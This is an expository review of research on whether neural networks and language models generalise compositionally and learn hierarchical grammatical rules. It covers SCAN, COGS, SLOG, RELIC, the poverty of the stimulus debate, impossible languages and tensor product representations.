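*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) applied this method to the networks of the time with a test called SCAN, in which a network translates commands into sequences of actions. For "jump twice", the network should jump two times. For "jump around right", it should turn right and then jump, and do both four times. SCAN has 20,910 commands, made from 13 words without recursion.

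Lake and Baroni tried 180 variants of recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time. The best variant for each test achieved these scores:

| Test commands | Correct |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% |

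The networks had plenty of practice with "jump", which made up about a tenth of all training steps. They had also learned "run twice", "walk twice" and "look twice". But they had not classed "jump" with the other verbs. Lake and Baroni compared the networks' internal vectors for different commands, using a measure on which 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. "Run" scored 0.73 with its nearest neighbour, "look", while "jump" scored only 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. "Turn left" was probably easier because turning left is also part of the answer to commands such as "walk left", so the networks had produced that action in many contexts.

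With the longer sequences, some of the networks' errors came from stopping at the wrong point. When Lake and Baroni forced the networks to produce the right number of actions, the best score rose from 20.8 to 60.2 per cent.

### COGS and SLOG

COGS uses a larger fragment of English. The network translates each sentence into a logical formula. The formula for "A hedgehog ate the cake" describes an act of eating, with a hedgehog as the eater and the cake as the thing eaten. The withheld combinations include "hedgehog" as an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog".

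Transformers and two kinds of LSTM scored 96 to 99 per cent on new sentences from the training distribution, but only 16 to 35 per cent on 21 types of combination withheld from training. Nearly all their successes on these combinations involved a known word in a new role. On new structures, such as deeper nesting, they scored close to zero. A transformer with five times as many parameters did no better. Increasing the number of training examples for each withheld word from one to 100 helped, but this applies only to words.

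*SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) extends COGS to 17 types of new structure and removes two other possible causes of failure. In COGS, every test of depth also tests length, because deeper sentences are longer. SLOG's training set includes depths 0 to 2 and depth 4, so a test at depth 3 involves a new depth but not unusually long sentences. In COGS's training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" occur only in objects, and so only late in the sentence. A network could tie them to late positions, much as the position learner would. SLOG therefore adds to the training set 100 standalone phrases such as "the cat on the table" and 100 with a relative clause.

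"SLOG: A Structural Generalization Benchmark for Semantic Parsing" tested a transformer trained only on SLOG and two models pretrained on large amounts of text, T5 and LLaMA. It also tested the AM-Parser, in which a neural network predicts how the words fit together and hand-written rules then combine their meanings.

| Type of sentence | Transformer, SLOG only | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
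| "… that Emma said that …", depth 5–12 | 0.9% | 5.3% | 12.1% | 100% |
| Clauses nested in the middle, depth 3 | 0% | 64.1% | 50.7% | 100% |
| Clauses nested in the middle, depth 5–12 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.5% |
| "The cake on the table burned" | 0% | 0.8% | 28.9% | 57.6% |
| "What did Emma give to the cat?" | 16.0% | 98.5% | 8.6% | 29.4% |
| "What did Emma say that the cat found?" | 4.9% | 24.9% | 3.0% | 0% |
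| All 17 types | 27.1% | 40.6% | 40.1% | 70.8% |

Given "A cat on the mat froze", the transformers often identified the mat as the thing that froze. The rule learner from the toy language would make the same mistake in English, because it picks the noun directly before the verb. That rule is correct at every depth in the toy language, where nothing can come between a subject and its verb. A network that learned it from simple English sentences would have learned a pattern that holds in those sentences but is not the rule of English grammar.

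In the tests at depths 5 to 12, none of the transformers produced a correct formula longer than the longest in training, which fits the theory on length generalisation. T5 also struggled with deeply nested phrases like "in the box on the mat" even when the formula was of a familiar length, getting only 37 per cent right.

The smallest LLaMA model is about thirty times the size of the T5 model that Li and colleagues used, but their overall scores are almost identical. LLaMA was better with modified subjects and much worse with questions. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) describes two ways of giving T5 extra training in rearranging sentences according to their syntax. These raised its accuracy on clauses nested five or more deep in the middle of a sentence by 8 and 14 percentage points.

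### Practice on many small grammars

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, got much better results from a standard transformer by changing how they trained it. In their method, which they call meta-learning for compositionality, each training episode used a new small language. The input contained some example instructions with their answers, followed by a new instruction to carry out. Because the words changed meaning between episodes, memorising them was useless, and the network had to work out their meanings from the examples and combine them.

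They gave 25 people the same kind of task. The participants saw 14 instructions in made-up words, each with a row of coloured circles as its answer. Some words stood for a colour and others for an operation on the rest of the instruction. The participants then had to answer ten new instructions.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| All new instructions | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Answers longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |

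The match between these scores is less impressive than it looks. To make the network err as people do, Lake and Baroni sometimes trained it on the kinds of wrong answers people give, at about the rate people give them. A network that learns well from this training will score near 80 per cent. The scores also come from the most systematic of ten training runs, with answers sampled at random according to the network's probabilities. When that same network always gave its most probable answer, it got everything right.

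A more general criticism is that Lake and Baroni tailored the training to the test. The episodes had the same format as the test and used similar rules, so the network had practised the skill the test measured. The network could infer some rules that hadn't occurred in its training, which partly answers the criticism. Lake and Baroni also say that they are modelling the skills of adults, not how people acquire them.

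They applied a variant of the method to SCAN and COGS, swapping the meanings of words between episodes, and report error rates below one per cent for new words and new word combinations. These figures do not cover new sentence structures. The swapping also shows that any verb can go wherever another verb can, which the original training sets leave open. This is good evidence that the gap around "jump" is an accident.

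Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for an explanation of systematicity remains, although the criticism doesn't rescue their claim that networks of this sort can't be systematic. Lake and Baroni trained one version of the network only to copy answers from the examples in its input, and it predicted people's responses very badly. The network's design therefore isn't enough to produce systematicity without the right training. Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, argue that people also get plenty of experience with symbolic systems. They think symbols describe the problems that both people and networks have to solve, while a neural network may be a better description of how people solve them.

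*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* also reports that after training on many tasks, a network could handle colour and animal combinations that were missing from the examples in its input. Like people, it did better when related examples came in blocks than when they were mixed.

### A grammar in the prompt

*RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the rules instead of making them learn the rules from examples. The prompt contains a grammar and a string, and the model has to determine whether the grammar generates the string. For example, a very small grammar might require every string to consist of the pair "t43 t51" followed by the pair "t66 t72". It generates only "t43 t51 t66 t72", so the model should reject "t51 t43 t66 t72". The actual test used 200 randomly generated grammars with up to 500 rules for combining symbols, and strings of up to 50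 symbols.

In 2025, Petty and colleagues tested eight models with grammars and strings of various sizes. OpenAI's o3, which writes out hidden reasoning before it answers, was right 70.4 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. GPT-4.1-mini scored 63.4 per cent and o4-mini 59.2 per cent. The other five scored between 47.9 and 54.1 per cent. Most of the models did well on small grammars and short strings, but all fell to about chance on the largest grammars.

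The written reasoning shows how this happened. On an easy problem, GPT-4.1-mini tried each way of dividing a five-symbol string, applied a recursive rule three times and reached a full derivation. On harder problems, the GPT-4.1 models increasingly gave up on derivations and relied on irrelevant clues such as the string's length. The number of steps in standard parsing methods grows with the cube of the string's length, so a string of 50 symbols takes a thousand times as many steps as one of five. But as problems got harder, the models' reasoning grew to only around a tenth of the permitted length and then got shorter. Petty and colleagues call this "quiet quitting". They infer that o3 and o4-mini did the same, since their hidden reasoning also got shorter, though nobody outside OpenAI could read it.

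Linguists would attribute such a failure in people to performance. The models could describe a correct method and carry it out on a small scale, much as readers can follow one clause nested inside another but not three. But limited memory is a weaker explanation for the models' failure, since the whole grammar was in their input and they had plenty of room left to work. Petty and colleagues also trained two small models directly on examples of the task, but this made no significant difference.

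All eight models are far behind those of late 2026, so their scores are evidence only about that generation. The method will stay useful for longer, because researchers can generate larger grammars as models improve. Petty and colleagues drew their invalid strings at random, and they recommend testing stronger models on invalid strings made by slightly changing valid ones, which are harder to reject.

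### What is new to a model trained on the internet?

Withholding "hedgehog" from the object position tests generalisation only if the network learns English from the training set alone. T5 and LLaMA had already been trained on a great deal of English before SLOG. That text surely included questions like "What did Emma give to the cat?", so T5 may have scored 98.5 per cent on such questions without recombining familiar parts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the score reflects earlier exposure or compositional generalisation. They cite Najoung Kim, Tal Linzen and Paul Smolensky, who found in 2022 that uncontrolled exposure to words makes pretrained models look better at compositional generalisation than they are.

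Deep nesting in the middle of a sentence is a better test in this respect, since real text hardly ever contains it. Both pretrained models scored zero on it at depths of 5 or more. But seeing a construction in pretraining evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can translate it into SLOG's formulas. LLaMA scored only 8.6 per cent on the questions, though its training data must have included countless questions of this kind.

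The SCAN test has been on the internet since 2017 and COGS since 2020, so a high score from a recent model could partly reflect memory of the answers. Conklin notes that the usual response to failures of generalisation has been to add training data, which makes a model less likely to meet anything new. This is a sensible way to build a useful system, but it makes it harder to tell whether neural networks can handle new combinations of familiar parts.

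Researchers can avoid the problem by inventing the language, as in the experiments with coloured circles and with grammars in the prompt. There are so many possible grammars that a model has almost certainly never been trained on the one in its prompt. But its training data may well include descriptions of the task and of the standard algorithms for solving it. Success would then show that the model can apply a known method to a new grammar, which is still a kind of generalisation, but not that it discovered the method.

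Researchers can also search the training text when it is available. Griffiths and colleagues cite a study in which about 67 per cent of the sentences GPT-2 produced had a syntactic structure found nowhere in its training data. The sentences generally obeyed the rules of syntax, so the new structures weren't simply mistakes. Unlike a test such as SLOG, however, generating text freely lets a model avoid any construction it can't handle.

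### Built-in rules and learned rules

The AM-Parser scores 70.8 per cent on SLOG and T5 scores 40.6 per cent. Wei argues in the paper on computational complexity that these scores aren't comparable, because the AM-Parser never has to learn how to combine meanings. It only learns where each hand-written operation applies. Wei compares it to a student who has half the answers in advance, competing with one who has none.

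Comparing the two scores still helps to show what T5 lacks. A network that is given the operations can learn the rest well enough to handle clauses nested twelve deep. But built-in rules also limit what a system can do. The version of the AM-Parser in these tests can't represent a connection that crosses over the main verb, such as the one between "what" and "found" in "What did Emma say that the cat found?". It failed on every such question, and no amount of training data would have helped.

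It isn't always obvious which rules are built into a system. Wei (2026), in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, describes a system that learns to combine phrases and scores 67.3 per cent on SLOG, with perfect scores on all the tests of depth. It reduces BERT's representation of each word to one of 32 codes. A small network then repeatedly updates each position using only its immediate neighbours, until the parts have merged into a sentence. However, Wei designed the system's 24 grammatical types by hand, and trained the network on step-by-step analyses produced with explicit rules for merging them. So the network learned its rules from examples, but these spelled out the structure of each sentence, unlike the examples T5 was trained on.

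Wei also analysed the system's errors on questions that contain a modified noun, where it scored 41.4 per cent. Wei divided these questions into ten patterns and found that the system got every example right in six and every example wrong in the other four. An average that suggests a partial grasp of a construction can therefore combine complete success on some structures with complete failure on others. Wei attributes the failures on questions to a training set without any questions, but by Li and colleagues' description it includes "What did Emma see?", so that can't be the whole explanation.

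People may have built-in rules too, as the poverty of the stimulus argument was meant to show. If they do, we can't deny that a machine generalises linguistically just because its designer supplied some of the rules. We can only say that its score is not evidence that those rules can be learned.

### Success on ordinary new sentences

Most of the attention has gone to the networks' failures on withheld combinations, but their 99.8 per cent accuracy on random SCAN commands also needs an explanation. Every test command was new, so a table of memorised commands would have scored zero. A network trained on only four per cent of the commands still got about 93 per cent of the rest right. Lake and Baroni point out that most sentences occur only once even in a large collection of text, so a network that translates well must also be generalising somehow.

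A command in SCAN is either a single phrase, such as "jump around left twice", or two phrases joined by "and" or "after". There are 102 possible phrases, which gives 102 single commands and 2 × 102 × 102 = 20,808 joined ones. In a random two per cent of the commands, each phrase appears about eight times. A learner could store all 102 phrases whole, learn what "and" and "after" do, and get every command right without treating "jump" as a separate part. Such a learner would fail on "jump twice" if it had only seen "jump".

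This learner is systematic, but the parts it combines are phrases, not words. It handles thousands of commands that were not in its training data by combining familiar parts, so it has not merely memorised that data. The real networks needed more than one example of each part, since they scored only about 54 per cent when trained on two per cent of the commands. Usage-based linguists think that people also store many ready-made phrases, but a person who learns the verb "jump" can put it into those phrases, which this learner cannot do.

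## Which rule do neural networks learn when the data fit several?

English speakers turn a statement into a yes-no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "can" or "is", to the front. "The girl can swim" becomes "Can the girl swim?" A learner who has heard only short questions might have picked up either of two rules:

- Move the first auxiliary in the sentence.
- Move the auxiliary of the main clause.

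Both rules turn "The girl can see the dogs that will bark" into "Can the girl see the dogs that will bark?" They give different results when a relative clause describes the subject, as in "The girl who is singing can swim". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Can the girl who is singing swim?", while moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Is the girl who singing can swim?"

The first-auxiliary rule is linear, meaning it depends only on word order. The main-auxiliary rule is hierarchical, because a learner has to treat "the girl who is singing" as a unit to apply it. Both rules cover infinitely many sentences, so a network that picks the wrong one has still learned a rule.

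### The poverty of the stimulus

Chomsky used questions like these to argue that children are born with knowledge about language. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set out the argument roughly as follows:

1. A child has to find the right rule among several candidates.
2. The sentences that the child hears don't rule out most of the wrong ones.
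3. Children reliably find the right rule anyway.
4. It isn't obvious how a general-purpose learner could do this.
5. Children must therefore have biases specific to language that guide them to it.

The evidence for step 3 includes a 1987 experiment by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama with children aged three to five. The children made many mistakes, but in most of them, such as "Can the girl who is singing can swim?", they put the right auxiliary at the front and repeated it in its old place.

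For step 2, Julie Legate and Charles Yang estimated in 2002 that fewer than 0.1 per cent of the sentences children hear can help them decide between the two rules. But a child who has heard ten million words, at about five words per sentence, has heard two million sentences, so up to about 2,000 of them could help. Whether a few hundred or a thousand examples are too few depends on the learner.

Gold's theorem supports a mathematical version of the argument, but researchers can also test the move from step 4 to step 5 by experiment. They train a network that has no built-in grammar on sentences that fit both rules, then test it on sentences that fit only one. If the network learns the hierarchical rule, children might not need a bias specific to language either.

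### Networks that read one word at a time

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained networks to read a statement and then either copy it or turn it into a question. The statements came from a small grammar with 75 words, and all the training questions fitted both rules. During training, statements with a relative clause on the subject appeared only in the copying task. In the test, the networks had to turn such statements into questions. Most networks got the first word out but garbled the rest, so McCoy and colleagues scored only the first word, which is enough to tell the two rules apart.

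They trained nine designs of recurrent network 100 times each. Eight designs did well on new sentences of the training kind. Two of these usually moved the main auxiliary, with median scores of 78 and 64 per cent on the deciding questions. The other six scored between 1 and 43 per cent. Scores for the design with a median of 64 per cent ranged from 17 to 90 per cent, depending on the randomly chosen starting weights and order of examples.

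Some of the differences came from whether the network's internal values were limited, which has no obvious connection with grammar. The GRU, one type of recurrent unit, keeps its internal values between −1 and 1. The LSTM lets some of its values grow, which makes counting words easier. When McCoy and colleagues put a similar limit on an LSTM, its score rose from 5 to 43 per cent. Removing the limit from a GRU lowered its score from 78 to 54 per cent.

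A second task checked whether the successful designs preferred hierarchical rules in general. The networks had to put sentences such as "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The correct verb is "swims", which agrees with "zebra", but a network that matches the verb to the nearest noun will produce "swim". None of the nine designs scored above 4 per cent, so the two that had done well on questions had done so for some reason other than a general preference for hierarchical rules.

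Only one network learned the hierarchical rule in both tasks, scoring 99 and 94 per cent. McCoy and colleagues had given it the correct grammatical tree for each sentence and designed its calculations to follow the branches. It scored below 10 per cent when they gave it the wrong trees. An ordinary network that received the correct trees as brackets in the text scored 35 per cent on questions and zero on tenses. The tree network also learned the linear rules when its training examples clearly supported them. McCoy and colleagues concluded that a network may need syntactic structure in its design to generalise as people do, at least if it learns from text alone.

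### Speech to children

Children hear far more varied sentences than a 75-word grammar produces, and some of the sentences they hear might point indirectly to the right rule. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained LSTMs and transformers on about 8.5 million words that North American adults had said to children. Both kinds of network predicted this speech better than a good model based on five-word sequences.

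The networks then chose among six versions of a question. For the statement "The dog who has seen a boy did try", the correct version is "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?" Both designs most often chose versions like "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", and the correct version was the second least popular of the six. The most popular version differs from the correct one only in its first word, so the networks had evidently learned something about relative clauses. But they missed the link between "did" and "try", which are separated by seven words in the question.

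In another experiment, the networks learned to turn statements into questions from 10,870 pairs taken from the same kind of speech. They almost always got the first word right on ordinary new pairs, but where the two rules give different answers, they followed the linear rule more often than the hierarchical one. Some of their choices fitted neither rule. With certain combinations of auxiliaries, they usually started the question with the same auxiliary, wherever it stood in the statement.

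Yedetore and colleagues lean towards the view that learners need a hierarchical bias. They reason that if the speech contained evidence clear enough for some general-purpose learners, LSTMs and transformers, the best available, could probably have used it. They acknowledge that their text left out intonation, meaning and everything a child can see.

### Longer training and a different task

Researchers often stop training a network when it stops improving on new sentences like those it was trained on. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, continued training for 300,000 steps on McCoy and colleagues' data. At the usual stopping point, their transformers averaged less than 40 per cent on the questions that reveal which rule a network has learned. By the end, they averaged around 80 per cent, and several runs were nearly perfect.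 The shallowest and deepest transformers rarely or never switched to the hierarchical rule.

Besides training for longer, Murty and colleagues used language models, which learn to predict the statement as well as the output. The networks in the earlier experiments learned only to produce the output from a given statement. For "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait" and its question, a language model has to predict 21 symbols, including punctuation and the task marker, while a network that only produces the question has to predict the last ten.

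*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five ways of training transformers on five grammatical tasks. Only language modelling consistently led the transformers to learn the hierarchical rule, and they averaged about 76 per cent on English questions. A GRU network trained as a language model also learned the hierarchical rule for questions, without any trees. So the failures McCoy and colleagues reported were at least partly due to the training task, and their conclusion about network design was too strong.

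Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the hierarchical rule is simpler when a learner has to account for whole sentences. They tested this on verb agreement by comparing four grammars. One was hierarchical and had 38 rules. Another was linear and needed 63 rules for sentences of the same variety. A third merely listed the sentence patterns in the data, and the fourth let any type of word follow any other. They scored each grammar G on the data D with Bayes' rule:

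log p(G | D) = log p(G) + log p(D | G) + constant

The term p(G) is higher for grammars with fewer categories and rules, and p(D | G) is higher for grammars that fit the data closely. In the table, numbers closer to zero are better.

| Grammar | Simplicity, 120 patterns | Fit, 120 patterns | Total, 120 patterns | Total, 12 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
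| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| List of patterns | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| Any order | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

With 120 sentence patterns, the hierarchical grammar is the best choice because the linear one fits only slightly better and is much more complicated. With 12 patterns, the data are too uniform to justify either, and the any-order grammar is the best choice. Transformers trained on the 120 patterns likewise nearly always made the verb agree with its subject, while those trained on the 12 patterns had no preference for either rule. This is a neat result, but two datasets are a small basis for a general explanation.

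A network can also contain both rules at once. Ahuja and colleagues took a transformer that scored 30 per cent on the deciding questions and switched off some of its attention heads, the components that draw on other words in the text. Switching off one set of heads left a network that always followed the main-auxiliary rule, and switching off another left one that always followed the first-auxiliary rule. They chose the heads using 100 deciding examples. The same procedure failed on untrained networks, so it can't have created the rules by itself. When they added 10,000 deciding examples to the 100,000 training examples, they could no longer find a part of the network that followed the first-auxiliary rule.

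### The make-up of the data

Which rule a network learns depends heavily on the sentences it is trained to copy, although none of them are questions. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained 50 transformers on each of several versions of the data. When none of the copied statements had a relative clause on the subject, all 50 transformers failed to learn the main-auxiliary rule. When all the statements had one, most of the transformers learned it. Every transformer scored 100 per cent on new sentences like those in its training data, whichever version it had trained on.

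The training data don't show how to form the deciding questions, but these statements provide plenty of indirect evidence that the language has hierarchical structure. In "my walruses who don't sing do move", the verb "do" agrees with "walruses" across the relative clause, so learning to predict such sentences trains a network to connect a subject to a distant auxiliary.

Mixing the two types of statement made the results unstable. Some runs settled on one rule and scored either 100 or 0 per cent on the deciding questions, while the scores of others fluctuated throughout training. The number of different tree structures in the copied statements also mattered. With fewer than five, the transformers handled those structures correctly but couldn't extend the rule to others. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, they reliably learned the rule.

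This may help explain why the networks failed on speech to children. The training task can't be the reason, since the networks were language models, but sentences averaging five words can't often have a relative clause in the subject. Still, according to *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024), other researchers have found that training on simpler language first can give networks a hierarchical bias.

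Yang and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on collections of 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. Speech made up about three-quarters of each collection except the largest. They tested the networks on yes-no questions and three other constructions that linguists have used in arguments about the poverty of the stimulus. One was the shortening of "want to", which English speakers allow in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?" The networks scored above chance after only 10 million words, but they improved more slowly than children do as the amount of text grew. Yang and colleagues also tried three built-in biases, which improved the networks' grammar in general, but each helped with only some of the four constructions.

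The test of questions was easier than Yedetore and colleagues'. The networks had to prefer sentences like "Will the man who did read the book leave?" to ones like "Did the man who read the book will leave?" None of the options contained the kind of error in "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", so a network that makes that error could still pass.

### Languages that no human speaks

Other researchers have compared whole languages instead of single rules. In 2023, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull described language models as "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible", because they would learn languages that no child could. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested this by training GPT-2 from scratch on English text and on altered versions of it. The alterations included:

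- putting the words of each sentence in random order
- rearranging them in a fixed way that depends on the sentence's length
- reversing the order of the words
- moving the verb's ending four words to the right, as in "Ann sleep in the old house -s".

GPT-2 learned ordinary English faster than the altered versions, which Kallini and colleagues took as evidence against Chomsky's claim.

Critics have objected to nearly every comparison. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) points out that GPT-2 had serious trouble with only two of the languages and learned several others almost as easily as English. Bolhuis and colleagues add that the differences could be due to computational complexity unrelated to language.

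They have a good case for random word order, because scrambling raises the loss of even an ideal model. The five words of "Ann says that Ben sleeps" can go in 120 orders, so predicting a random order adds log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits. Scrambling also makes the sentence indistinguishable from "Ben says that Ann sleeps", which removes 1 bit if the two were equally likely, so the net increase is about 5.9 bits. A fixed, reversible rearrangement adds nothing to the ideal loss, so if a network does worse on it, that does reflect the network's own bias.

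Tim Hunter objected in 2025 to the comparison in which the verb's ending was moved. In the version that GPT-2 learned more easily, the ending came directly after the verb, and placing it there requires no knowledge of phrases. The experiment therefore compared a distance of zero words with a distance of four, and did not test whether GPT-2 finds hierarchical rules easier than counting.

*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) argues that the ranking of the altered languages from less to more impossible is arbitrary, because nobody knows which languages are impossible for people. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) applied the method to more languages and found that GPT-2 usually learned an altered language about as easily as the original. But *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*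 (2026) tested altered languages whose rules depend on fixed positions in the sentence, and again found that models learned them less efficiently than natural language.

Bolhuis and colleagues also cite two studies in which models learned backward English as well as normal English. This is a poor test of whether models are sensitive to hierarchy, because reversing a sentence keeps all its phrases together. The toy language in reverse has sentences such as "sleeps Ben that says Ann", and two rules still generate all of them:

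- Sentence → sleeps N
- Sentence → Sentence that says N

The result is more relevant to whether networks share people's biases, but answering that also requires knowing how people would cope with backward English. Bolhuis and colleagues mention brain-imaging experiments in which a group of brain areas including Broca's area responded differently to possible and impossible rules. The results aren't directly comparable, because the imaging is evidence about how people process the rules, while the GPT-2 experiments measured how quickly the model learned.

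Kallini and colleagues' results show, at most, that GPT-2 has a bias towards languages in which nearby words help predict each other. Human languages are like this, so such a bias would favour them over many scrambled languages. It wouldn't by itself lead a learner to choose the main-auxiliary rule.

### People and language models learning the same rules

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave language models a task that people had already done in a 2016 experiment by Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman. The participants learned an invented adjective, such as "wudsy", from sets of coloured shapes. After each set, they found out which shapes were wudsy. If the first wudsy shape is a small blue circle, the word might mean "small", "blue", "circle" or "blue or large", among other things. The experiment covered 112 rules,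 with about 22 people for each. The language models received the same shapes as text.

On the last quarter of the objects, Gemma-7B, a fairly small model from Google, labelled 84.0 per cent correctly, compared with 83.5 per cent for people. GPT-4 scored 81.3 per cent. It did better than people on rules that combine features with "and", "or" and "not", but worse on rules that compare an object with the rest of its set.

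Loo and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to state its rule each time. Its labels matched its stated rule about 96 per cent of the time, but the rule was often a long list of conditions that only approximated the right one. When the right rule was "same color as another object", GPT-4 gave "large circle or medium triangle or (small circle and (not green))", which fitted only 39 per cent of the labels it had seen. For rules that compare objects like this, it never ended up with a correct one. A Bayesian model with built-in logical concepts and a preference for short rules found the correct rule in 22.7 per cent of these cases.

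People may use approximations too. Loo and colleagues trained Gemma-7B to imitate people's answers on one set of examples and tested it on another. Its answers accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in people's answers and matched them more closely than the Bayesian model's did. The trained model also imitated people well on 20 rules left out of the training, as long as the rules used familiar logical concepts, but not on a rule about the majority colour.

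Loo and colleagues' experiment shows that a network without built-in logical concepts can acquire a preference among rules that resembles people's. It doesn't show that Gemma-7B started out with people's biases. When the researchers trained it on the correct labels instead of people's answers, it became more accurate but explained only 57.6 per cent of the variation, and without any extra training it explained even less. The experiment also doesn't establish where the logical concepts came from, since the models had already been trained on a great deal of text containing "and", "or" and "not".

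### Do language models refute Chomsky?

Steven Piantadosi, who helped run the original "wudsy" experiment, thinks language models have settled the wider dispute. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, he argues that their success undermines virtually every strong claim that language is innate, because they learned grammar by predicting text, without the principles that generative linguists considered necessary. As an example, he gives a grammatical and coherent story that ChatGPT wrote in early 2023 about ants sinking an aircraft carrier. A search for one of its opening phrases found no match on the internet.

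Piantadosi also argues that a trained model is a genuine theory of language. Suppose a physicist doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance *r* or with its square. The physicist could write both possibilities into one formula:

F = α × 1/*r* + (1 − α) × 1/*r*²

If the measurements give an α close to 0, they support the inverse-square law. So fitting a parameter can be a way to choose between theories. Piantadosi sees training a language model as the same process with billions of parameters, except that researchers must then work out which theory they have found.

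Among generative linguists, Bolhuis and colleagues reply that if models learn impossible languages as well as possible ones, studying them can't show us how children learn. This objection would be strong if its premise were secure, but experimental results on it conflict. Other critics, including Roni Katzir and Jordan Kodner, renew Chomsky's objection that being improbable is different from being ungrammatical. In *On the Compatibility of Generative AI and Generative Linguistics*, Portelance and Jasbi (2025) answer much as Futrell and Mahowald do, arguing that a model trained on strings can also learn the structures behind them.

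The amount of data is a more serious problem for Piantadosi. Large models train on hundreds of billions of words, while children hear fewer than 100 million by the age of five. The argument from the poverty of the stimulus concerns what a learner can work out from a child's experience, so a model trained on much of the internet can't refute it. The small transformers that learned the main-auxiliary rule are better evidence, because their training data contained no questions that could decide between the rules. They show that a learner can learn the hierarchical rule without a built-in preference for trees. But their data came from artificial grammars and included many helpful sentences, and the networks trained only on speech to children mostly learned the wrong rule.

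Portelance and Jasbi think language models and Chomsky's programme are compatible. They treat the untrained network as a theory of what a learner starts with, and the trained one as a grammar of a particular language. They judge models by three standards Chomsky proposed in the 1960s. A model is observationally adequate if it produces the right sentences. It is descriptively adequate if it also gives them the right structure, so that "pancakes or bacon and eggs" has two analyses, one for each meaning. It is explanatorily adequate if it also explains why a learner with a child's data arrives at this grammar and not another. Portelance and Jasbi say large language models fall especially short of the third standard, because they need far more data than children and still have trouble with things children learn early, such as negation.

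## Is there shared structure inside trained language models?

A grammar divides "cats chase dogs" into a subject, a verb and an object. A language model turns the same words into vectors of thousands of numbers, with no visible grammatical parts. We can't tell from the model's output whether those vectors contain anything like a subject or an object, because the model might produce the right sentences in some other way. Researchers have therefore looked for grammatical structure in the vectors themselves, and changed that structure to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

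### The binding problem

Many methods for interpreting neural networks treat a vector as a sum of simpler vectors, one for each concept it encodes. Suppose a network encodes "cats" as (1, 2) and "dogs" as (3, 1). We can ignore "chase", which adds the same vector in either order. "Cats chase dogs" gives (1, 2) + (3, 1) = (4, 3), and "dogs chase cats" gives (3, 1) + (1, 2) = (4, 3). Both sentences have the same vector, so it doesn't specify who is chasing whom. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, because the network needs a way to bind each word to its position.

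If the network had a separate vector for every combination, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object", learning one would not help it learn another.

Paul Smolensky published a more economical solution, called tensor product representations, in 1990. Each role, such as subject or object, has a vector of its own. To bind a word to a role, we multiply every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector. If the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1), then "cats" as subject is (1×1, 1×1, 2×1, 2×1), or (1, 1, 2, 2). We then add up the pairs:

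| | "Cats chase dogs" | "Dogs chase cats" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject pair | (1, 1, 2, 2) | (3, 3, 1, 1) |
| Object pair | (3, −3, 1, −1) | (1, −1, 2, −2) |
| Sum | (4, −2, 3, 1) | (4, 2, 3, −1) |

The sums are now different, and we can recover the words from them. To find the subject of the first sentence, we take the average of the first two numbers and the average of the last two, which gives (1, 2), or "cats". Half the difference within each pair gives the object, (3, 1), or "dogs". Recovery is exact as long as no role vector is a combination of the others, so with three roles, each role vector needs at least three numbers.

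Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a neural network either isn't systematic or is only the hardware for a symbol system. A network that uses tensor products is systematic, because it reuses the same vectors for "cats" and for "subject" in every sentence that needs them. If it can encode "dogs chase cats", it has everything it needs to encode "cats chase dogs". In Smolensky's view, it is also more than hardware for a symbol system, because networks only approximate symbol systems.

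Smolensky had shown how to design a network that works this way. It took much longer to find out whether ordinary networks arrive at the same solution through training.

### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested this by replacing a network's own vectors with the output of an equation:

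vector = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is the vector for a word, rᵢ is the vector for its role, and ⊗ is the multiplication described above. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result to match the network's way of arranging its numbers. The method has three steps:

1. Choose a set of roles, such as positions in a list.
2. Adjust f, r, W and b until the equation's vectors are as close as possible to the network's.
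3. Put the equation's vectors into the network in place of its own, and check whether it still gives the right answers.

Without step 3, a close numerical match might still miss the part of the vector that the network uses.

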